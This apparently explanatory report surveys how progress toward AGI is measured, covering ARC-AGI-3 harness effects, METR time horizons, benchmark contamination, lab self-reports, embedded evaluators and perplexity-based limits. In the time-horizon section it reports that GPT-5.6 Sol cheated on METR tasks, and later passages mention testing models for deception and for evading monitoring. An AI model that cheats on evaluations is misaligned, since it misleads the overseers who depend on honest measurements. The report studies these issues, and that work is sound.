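Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, which would make scores like these unnecessary. According to Morris and colleagues, they based this on language models' ability to discuss a huge range of topics, do many kinds of task, work in several languages and pick up a new task from a few examples. In their view, mistakes did not stop the models from being general, just as being slow does not stop a computer from being general-purpose.

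Morris and colleagues replied that generality requires adequate performance. A model that can attempt mathematics but often gets the answer wrong does not yet do mathematics well enough to count. But they also called the same models "Emerging AGI", so the two sides disagreed less about the models than about whether the lowest level should be called AGI.

A second reply, based on the ten-domain scores, is that the models of 2023 were not very broad. GPT-4 could write about almost any subject, but that is different from having every kind of ability, and Hendrycks and colleagues gave it zero in four of the ten domains: reasoning, memory storage, vision and hearing. This reply is weaker for GPT-5, which scored zero in only one domain. A newer model that can also remember what it learns might have no zeros, which would make the argument for AGI by breadth much stronger.

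### Is AGI too vague to measure?

Some researchers think it is a mistake to try to score progress against human abilities. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects definitions that range from flexible, reliable intelligence comparable to a human's to outperforming the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. Choosing tasks and weights also means judging which abilities matter, and a precise percentage can hide that judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that their equal weights are only one reasonable choice. If memory storage were worth 20 points and the other nine domains shared the remaining 80, GPT-5 would score about 51%.

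Morris and colleagues take the opposite view and call an AGI benchmark a "valuable north-star goal" for researchers. They argue that trying to measure something complicated forces people to be clear about what they mean, even if the measurement is imperfect. The ten-domain score is some evidence for this, because it drew attention to a specific weakness, memory storage, that people could easily have missed in a general argument about AGI.

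The objection applies most strongly to the total score. AGI Society wrote in September 2026 that no test of AGI is generally accepted, and a percentage cannot settle a disagreement about what the term means. But the individual results are useful whether or not anyone calls the system AGI. They can show, for example, that a system cannot remember what it learned yesterday, and a later test can show whether its developers have fixed this.

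## What do tests on tasks show, and why do their results differ?

GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model that Brockman and Huang linked to AGI in September 2026, has scored both 99.9% and 62.7% on one well-known benchmark, and 97.6% and 41.4% on others. Astra can learn unfamiliar games at least as efficiently as people do and solve extremely hard mathematics problems, but it scores below 50% on a test of office work. Newer models score higher, but when the research group Epoch AI tried six of them on its own work, none met the standard it sets for employees. Results vary with the tasks that testers choose, the software they put around the model and the reliability they require.

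### Learning a game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of abstract, turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the aim, and plan how to achieve it. The games require only very basic knowledge, such as what an object is, so a system can't succeed by having read a lot. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently, and the benchmark tests a small part of that ability.

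To measure efficiency, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and counted their actions. The human baseline for each level is the median count among the players who finished it. A system that needs more actions than this loses marks, so a score below 100% can reflect extra actions as well as unsolved levels. Because the baseline leaves out players who failed, it is somewhat harder to match than a typical person's performance.

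Astra beat the baseline on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games. ARC Prize found that a leading model usually plays about as efficiently as a person once it understands how a game works.

These results came from a run in which Astra kept its reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions) and at several settings for how much it reasons before acting.

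| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard harness discards Astra's private reasoning after each request, so Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes. The second harness keeps the private reasoning and compresses the conversation when it gets too long.

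Judging by the table, Astra's main difficulty with the standard harness seems to have been keeping track of what it had already worked out. It scored at least 96.7% at every setting when it kept its reasoning, but its score depended heavily on effort when it didn't. Each run without the earlier reasoning also cost more, roughly $26,000 to $50,000 instead of $17,000 to $23,000, probably because Astra had to redo the same work.

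### Which score describes Astra?

吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, argues that 62.7% is closer to the model's own ability, while 99.9% belongs to a complete system that OpenAI has optimised. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it gives every company's model the same interface, which makes the scores comparable, and because ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The harness supplies all the information needed to solve each game, so a model that fails has either misunderstood the game or written itself poor notes, and good note-taking is a useful skill in any long job.

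OpenAI defends the higher score by arguing that nobody uses its models the way the standard harness does. According to OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, ChatGPT and its coding product Codex both retain reasoning and compress long conversations. Turning on the same two settings tripled scores on the benchmark's public games and cut the text the model produced to a sixth. OpenAI did not design the settings for this benchmark. The people in ARC Prize's tests could also remember their earlier thinking, so a test that discards the model's earlier reasoning is hardly a like-for-like comparison.

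The higher score better shows whether the system on sale can learn these games, but it is comparable with other models' scores only if those models get the same help. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, has a table that lists Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was tested without the two settings. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still an enormous improvement for models released within months of each other.

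Newer results also depend on the setup used to run the model. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Mowshowitz. He also reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup, which puts it ahead of Astra when both use that setup.

It is also hard to distinguish the model from its harness. In a third setup, Astra could write and run code, and it built its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote separate programs to find a route, handle combat and predict where the guards would go. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize attributes the result to the model and its tools together.

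Even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would leave most of AGI untested. Walsh told Information Age that the benchmark measures "a very specific part of AGI", which is how well a system reasons about new problems and adapts to them. Most jobs lack the fixed rules and definite end that the benchmark's games have.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares them with people by the length of the tasks the models can do. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a given probability. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model usually finishes them much faster than the person would.

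METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and computer security, who have about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as fast as they can. It averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

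P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵏ)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon and *k* sets how steeply the curve falls. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. For a model with a 12-hour horizon and a *k* of 1, the formula gives an 80% chance on a three-hour task and a 20% chance on a 48-hour one.

A 50% success rate is convenient for measurement, but few employers would accept it. A model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon. Huxiu reported that Astra's horizon was 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%.

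Those figures probably belong to an older model. As of 2 September, the day before Astra's launch, METR had not added a model to its published list since May. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR had earlier estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The 70-minute figure is also implausibly low for Astra, because by Todd's count the best models had already reached three hours at 80% reliability in April.

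### What a large drop in reliability means

The Huxiu figures still help show what a large gap between the two horizons would mean. Suppose an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of a task. Its chance of finishing a task of length *t* is then e^(−λ*t*), where λ is the failure rate. That chance is 50% when λ*t* is 0.693 and 80% when λ*t* is 0.223, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. An agent with a 12-hour horizon at 50% would manage nearly four hours at 80%, rather than 70 minutes.

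A much larger drop suggests that the agent fails for a different reason. Suppose the agent cannot do 16% of tasks, whatever their length, and has a constant failure rate on the rest. If its 50% horizon were 12 hours, its 80% horizon would be about 68 minutes, because the impossible tasks would account for 16 of the 20 percentage points of failure allowed at the 80% level.

If an agent's failures are random, running it again will often work, and a user who can recognise a good result may be happy with 50% reliability. If the task contains something the agent cannot do, it will fail every time. METR found both kinds of failure in OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

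Measurement error can also create a gap between the two horizons. They had previously grown at similar rates, so one participant in the online discussion *METR Time Horizons* suggested that noise had inflated recent 50% figures.

Horizons become very short when the required success rate is higher. With a constant failure rate, an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have a 99% horizon of only about 10 minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

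### How far to trust the time horizons

METR has had trouble finding tasks long enough for the newest models. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged its collection of tasks from 170 to 228, of which 31 take people eight hours or more. But only five take 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

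Cheating made the measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol even less certain. METR estimated Sol's horizon at about 11 hours if it counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. It did not consider any of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure is safest for someone who needs the work done properly, but 11 hours could be too low because Sol may have been able to complete some of those tasks without cheating.

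The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for this. Taking people's failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people could more than double or halve them. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that makes every task seem twice as long also doubles every model's horizon, so the growth rate stays the same. METR's chart is therefore better evidence of how fast AI is improving than of how long a task any one model can do.

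On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase per year. According to Cotra, the length doubled a little less than twice a year between 2019 and 2025.

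METR's original tasks are unusually tidy, with complete instructions and results that a computer can check. For the update, METR also tried tasks that need judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

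Figures from inside the labs show a similar gap. OpenAI reported in November that its agents completed about 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80% reliability, time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's.

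Part of that gap comes from whose time the testers count. METR times people who are new to the task. An OpenAI researcher who has worked on a program for a year might fix it in three hours, while a newcomer might need several days. METR would use the newcomer's time, so it would count the same job as a much longer task. This probably does not explain a 33-fold difference, and METR itself has found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check does. Naam's figures are a good reason not to apply METR's horizons to ordinary research work, but they do not show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

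### Mathematics and office work

OpenAI's results for Astra show how much its performance varies between kinds of work.

| Test | What it involves | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best Claude model at the time | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Extremely hard mathematics | 83.0% | 87.8% | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Using a computer, with credit for partial success | 65.7% | 70.2% | 72.6% |
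| Agents' Last Exam | Complex professional tasks | 53.6% | 55.5% | 59.3% |
| ExploitGym | Turning known security flaws into working attacks | 30.3% | 30.4% | 42.4% |
| AutomationBench | Office processes | 18.1% | 31.4% | 41.4% |

AutomationBench belongs to Zapier, a company that sells software for automating office work. Zapier's Wade Foster said Astra's 41.4% was the highest score the company had recorded, in comments reposted by eChai Ventures as *GPT 6 Astra is here. We ran the numbers on AutomationBench*. Foster gives Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, a score of 28.8%, but OpenAI gives it 18.1%. The two may have used different settings or versions of the test. Astra's score is more than double Sol's by OpenAI's figures, but less than 50% higher by Foster's.

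Neither of them gives a human score for AutomationBench, so Astra's 41.4% does not show that it is worse than an office worker. A person new to the company might also fail many of the tasks. FrontierMath has the opposite problem as a guide to AGI. Almost nobody could come close to Astra's score, but very few jobs involve that kind of mathematics.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) comes closer to testing the sort of work people are paid to do at a computer. Hong gave those two models and four others real tasks from her employer, Epoch AI. None of the six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra rank highest on its index, which combines many benchmarks.

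This is direct evidence against the idea that leading models can already take over a skilled office job, but it comes from one employer with specialised research work. A model that can't take over such a job could still save the employer's staff a lot of time, and it might do better at a more routine job. OpenAI's Charter requires AGI to outperform people at "most" economically valuable work, so a system could meet that definition and still be unable to do some jobs.

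### Tests that Astra has not taken

A week after Astra's launch, AGI Society compared Astra's results with the tests of general intelligence that researchers had proposed since 1950. No one had directly tested Astra for some of the abilities these tests cover. The society had evidence only from earlier GPT models for Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and for the Lovelace Test, which requires a system to create something that its designers cannot explain from the way they built it.

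Some of the other tests were impossible to run that week. The Coffee Test, proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter an unfamiliar home and make coffee, so Astra would need a robot body. Goertzel's university test would take years.

Some of these omissions matter more than others. Making coffee has little bearing on Legg's minimal AGI, which covers only mental tasks, and today's chatbots already hold conversations very well. The university test would be more revealing, because a student has to remember in the third year what was taught in the first. None of the benchmarks in OpenAI's launch table tests a system over that long a period, so they provide little evidence about the long-term memory weakness that Hendrycks and colleagues found in earlier models.

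The society's list also includes robotics, driving, the ten tasks that Marcus and Brundage proposed, and the Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, which uses automatically generated environments and adjusts to agents that differ widely in speed and ability. ARC-AGI-3 is similar, but ARC Prize measures everything against human players, whereas the Anytime test's designers wanted it to suit any kind of intelligence.

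### Why the results disagree

The harness changed Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 percentage points, and requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% can cut a time horizon to a third or less. The choice of tests can affect how capable a model appears just as much. OpenAI's announcement began with Astra's near-perfect scores on FrontierMath, ARC-AGI-3 and a security test. Tables further down included the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Astra scored 61.2 on it, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 60.9 and behind three of Anthropic's models. OpenAI also reported each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort, which slightly favours models tested at many levels.

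Test material may also have been in a model's training data. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses known software flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra's training data might have described those flaws, so it built a new version of the test from flaws found between June and August 2026. Astra's score fell to 39.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Familiarity with the older flaws is a likely reason, but the new flaws may also be harder to exploit. Astra's lead over Sol was larger on the new version, so its progress was real even if its ability was lower than the 100% score suggested.

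Keeping the exact questions secret solves only part of this problem. A lab can still train a model on thousands of similar questions, which may improve its score without making it much better at anything else. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) found that the leading models of that year could still reason only in areas their knowledge covered. ARC-AGI-3 reduces the advantage of knowledge by using unfamiliar games, though labs can also train models on similar games.

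Finally, results depend on whether a task has a clear goal. 吴 concludes from Astra's scores that it can match or beat people when the rules are clear and the answer is checkable, but often fails when the process is long and the aim is vague. One reason to expect this is that labs train models with reinforcement learning, which works best with quick, reliable rewards. A computer can supply these for a proof or a program, but not for a research idea whose value may take years to appear.

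Running a shop is an extreme example of a task with an unclear goal. A San Francisco shop run by an AI system lost $62,000 in its first four months, according to Huxiu, after the AI fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave indiscriminately. Each decision may have looked reasonable on its own, but running a shop means weighing requests against whether the business can survive. Newer models should be tested for this kind of mistake, but it was not a failure of Astra, which was released months after the shop opened.

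However, clear goals do not fully explain why results differ. In ExploitGym, an attack either works or it doesn't, yet Astra succeeded only 42.4% of the time, almost the same as its score on AutomationBench. Some tasks with clear goals are very hard. To separate the effect of goal clarity from that of difficulty, a tester would need to give the same model, with the same harness, pairs of tasks that take people equally long, one with an exact goal and one with a vague goal.

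## Who can check a claim that AGI has been reached?

No outside body can yet check a claim to have built AGI, because none has both full access to the labs' best models and a definition that the labs accept. Microsoft and OpenAI once had a contract that depended on whether AGI had been reached, but they dropped that condition in April 2026. The public now relies mainly on what the labs report about themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI have given access to a few independent evaluators, but both companies can redact what the evaluators publish. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that labs compare their models by how well they predict text, which doesn't require a definition of AGI.

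### The AGI clause

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI agreed to license it some "pre-AGI technologies". If OpenAI built AGI, Microsoft would have no commercial rights to it, so Microsoft could lose its claim on OpenAI's best technology just as that technology became most valuable. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces this condition from the 2019 phrase to its end.

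OpenAI defined AGI in its Charter and later said that its non-profit board would decide when a system met the definition. The directors would have had to list the kinds of economically valuable work, decide whether manual jobs counted, and show that the system did most of that work better than people. They were also not neutral, because declaring AGI would have freed OpenAI from Microsoft's licence. Microsoft would therefore have had a strong reason to dispute the declaration in court.

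OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on a more concrete definition in 2023. According to documents that The Information reported in December 2024, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Accountants can check profits that have been earned, but this definition required only the "ability" to generate them, so someone would still have had to forecast what a system could earn. Profit is also a poor measure of how general a system is. A system that only placed advertisements might earn $100 billion. One as capable as any person might earn very little if several rivals sold the same thing cheaply. OpenAI was losing money at the time, so the threshold put AGI a long way off, which suited Microsoft.

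In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. The verdict now mattered less, because Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 even after AGI. But Microsoft would lose its exclusive right to sell access to them through its cloud service, as well as its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which otherwise ran until 2030. The panel would have needed members whom both companies trusted, access to unreleased models, and a definition to apply. The companies said in February 2026 that the contractual definition had not changed, but they did not publish it, so outsiders could not tell whether the panel would have judged profits, abilities or both.

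OpenAI also paid Microsoft a share of its revenue, and those payments were due to stop once the panel verified AGI. If OpenAI owed a hypothetical $10 billion a year, a verdict at the end of 2027 instead of the end of 2030 would have saved it $30 billion at Microsoft's expense. The panel would have had to justify that verdict by interpreting a term whose meaning researchers dispute.

On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that the payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Willison concluded from that phrase that the clause no longer applied. OpenAI said it wanted simplicity, certainty and predictability. Those reasons are believable, because both companies were planning enormous spending on data centres and a panel's verdict could have disrupted their budgets. Both companies also benefited, since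 OpenAI could now sell its products through any cloud provider and Microsoft's income no longer depended on what OpenAI's researchers achieved.

The change also let OpenAI talk about AGI with much less contractual risk. When Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" that September, he pointed out that neither company gained or lost anything under the contract. Under the earlier terms, Microsoft's lawyers would have examined such a statement closely.

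### The best models are not public

Any panel would have needed access to OpenAI's internal models, because the labs' most capable models are often unreleased. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model. They offered solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mowshowitz adds in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them.

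Mathematicians could check this work without access to the model, and computers could check the proofs that OpenAI supplied in a formal language. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised 14 others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

But a correct proof is evidence only of a model's mathematical ability. Outsiders could not ask the model to plan a journey, or correct a mistake and see whether it remembered the correction the next day. They also could not spend months searching it for weak points, as Legg's test for minimal AGI requires. A company can also choose which papers to publish.

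Anthropic is in a similar position. In December 2026 it published charts that include three unreleased models, from August, September and November. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. Outsiders also can't work out a model's ability from the amount of computing used to train it. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. He said that people tended to overestimate the number.

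Leaving out internal models affects estimates of the rate of progress as well as its level. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that from Anthropic's public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The internal models make that hard to believe. Including recent ones raised the estimated speed-up in Anthropic's progress from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times.

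### What OpenAI reports about its own research

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had itself set the goal, defined the term, taken the measurements and published the result.

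OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave more detailed figures on 18 November for tasks that the company's researchers handed to AI agents and the agents finished without help.

| Time the task would take a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the complex coding tasks involved in running finished models.

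OpenAI described its method in its September report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). An AI agent classified each piece of work as a success or a failure, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. It also found that people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks. The November figures cover only unaided work, so they use a stricter standard than counting every success.

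Leaving out uncertain cases can change a success rate substantially. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, succeed at 35, fail at 41 and produce 24 results that nobody can classify. The published success rate would be 35 out of 76, or 46%. The true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 59%, depending on the other 24. OpenAI's use of an AI system as the judge is another possible source of error, because a judge that is too lenient would raise every figure.

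The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks also changed between March and October. If agents always succeeded at 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, raising the share of easy tasks from 5% in March to 43% in October would lift the overall success rate from 23% to 46% with no improvement in the agents. OpenAI's researchers did start using agents much more to monitor training runs, which agents do well. But the shift would have had to be very large to explain the whole rise, so better models probably account for a good part of it.

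Other figures in the two reports measure activity. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October, at OpenAI's customer prices. This shows that researchers find the agents worth running, but because the company pays, they may run them even when the benefit is small. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team for three months of access to the best agents.

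Surveys of this kind are weak evidence. In May 2026 METR criticised Anthropic for relying on one, citing the small sample, the way Anthropic had framed the questions, and earlier research showing that people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a trial in which every participant had the same job, making a training program run faster, and was randomly assigned one of two Claude models. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them about 1.8 times as fast. This design rules out a changed mix of tasks as the explanation. But it was a small trial of one task, and it compared two models with each other, so it cannot show how much faster people work with AI than without it.

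The labs' figures are also hard to compare. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "led" a task if it did most of it from a broad instruction while a person supervised, and Anthropic based the figure partly on Claude's own ratings. OpenAI counted successes among the tasks that researchers had chosen to delegate, so a lab could score well on one measure and badly on the other.

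OpenAI's self-report is still useful because it contains information that nobody else could have collected, some of it unflattering, such as the failures at coding and the researchers' complaints about "AI slop". It is better evidence of a trend within OpenAI than of how capable the agents are in absolute terms. Even an exact figure would cover only AI research, and someone checking a claim of AGI would also need to know how the same system handles accounting, teaching or a family argument.

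### Evaluators inside the labs

One way to check a company's account is to have independent people work inside the company. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their combined work was equivalent to that of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed Anthropic staff about 15 times and studied internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models free of charge.

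METR used this access to estimate a roughly twofold speed-up, which led the AI Futures Project to bring its forecasts forward. METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's benchmark index. Since October 2025 the AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

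Readers cannot fully check this conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* begins with a notice about redactions. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. That is reasonable if the race is already too fast, but it also protects Anthropic's commercial lead. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, so readers know roughly what they are missing.

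The visit still changed what the public knew. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's private version of the same report gave a central estimate just under two and called a higher figure "plausible". METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's public statement was accurate, but it made the speed-up sound smaller than its own evidence suggested.

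METR also disagreed with Anthropic about a safety threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. A claim about AGI would lead to the same kind of disagreement, since evaluators and companies can look at the same data and place the threshold differently.

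Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. The comparison leaves out an important difference, since a bank cannot send its examiners away, whereas METR was at Anthropic by invitation. Evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to be tactful, although METR's published criticisms suggest that it has not held back much. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should demand the full report, which would give at least some elected officials the missing evidence.

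OpenAI announced a similar arrangement in November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has agreements with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Transluce, which builds tools for studying how models behave; and Goodfire, which examines their inner workings. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay of a few months would matter a great deal for a warning about a model that OpenAI was about to release, though it might not for a study of how models work.

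None of these agreements gives an evaluator the job of deciding whether a system is AGI. The October 2025 panel would have had that job, but the companies abolished it before it had anything to judge.

### Measuring models by perplexity

Labs could also publish a measurement that does not depend on a definition of AGI or a choice of tasks. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that labs compare how well their models predict text they have not seen, after pre-training but before any later training. It argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a huge quantity of text, and that later methods mainly put that intelligence to use.

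A model reads text in fragments, each a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to every possible next fragment. If *p*₁ to *pₙ* are the probabilities it gave to the fragments that really came next, then:

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *pₙ*) / *n*

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a test has three fragments and the model gives the correct ones probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10%. The negative natural logarithms of these are 0.105, 0.693 and 2.303. Their average, the loss, is 1.03, so the perplexity is e^1.03, or 2.8. This is about the same uncertainty as a choice between 2.8 equally likely options. If a newer model raises only the last probability, to 20%, the loss falls to 0.80 and the perplexity to 2.2.

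OpenAI's real figures cover a similar range. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems, which correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1. Because the difference compounds with each fragment, the later model gives the correct text of a 100-fragment passage a probability about 10 billion times as high (e²³).

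Pachocki wants labs to agree on common limits based on this score and other measurements. A lab would not cross a limit until it had reached an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that, unlike most benchmarks, the score has remained useful as models improved. It is also available before a lab has finished training the model.

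However, nobody knows which score would correspond to AGI. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's comment that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart. A limit set in advance would therefore be partly a guess about what a model at that score could do.

### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he published Anthropic's loss figures and called the score an excellent research tool, but described three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

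The first is that it ignores reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists Kaplan's examples from OpenAI's models:

| Model | Loss after pre-training (lower is better) | Score on Anthropic's index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

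A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was the more capable model. Mowshowitz noticed the same problem between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The loss OpenAI measured hardly changed, although GPT-5.2 could do far more. He adds that OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of text, and that a change in how it divides text into fragments may have distorted the comparison.

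Kaplan's second objection is that labs could cheat with almost no effort. A company could stay under the limit by changing the training method or the test format, which would make its score worse without making the model any weaker. An honest lab could also be misled. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves mathematically that a lower perplexity does not guarantee more correct predictions. For example, a model that always gives the correct answer a 51% probability is right every time and has a perplexity of 1.96. Suppose a second model gives the correct answer a 99% probability nine times out of ten, but the tenth time gives it only 30% and a wrong answer more. That model is wrong one time in ten, yet its perplexity is only 1.14.

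Third, Kaplan expects a limit on pre-training to push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic, Kaplan's company, has an interest in this argument because a limit would constrain it too. But his table shows how much ability a lab can add after pre-training, which supports the premise.

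Besides loss, Kaplan would track how capable a model is after training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear from very powerful AI, but measuring them brings back the difficulty of choosing tests.

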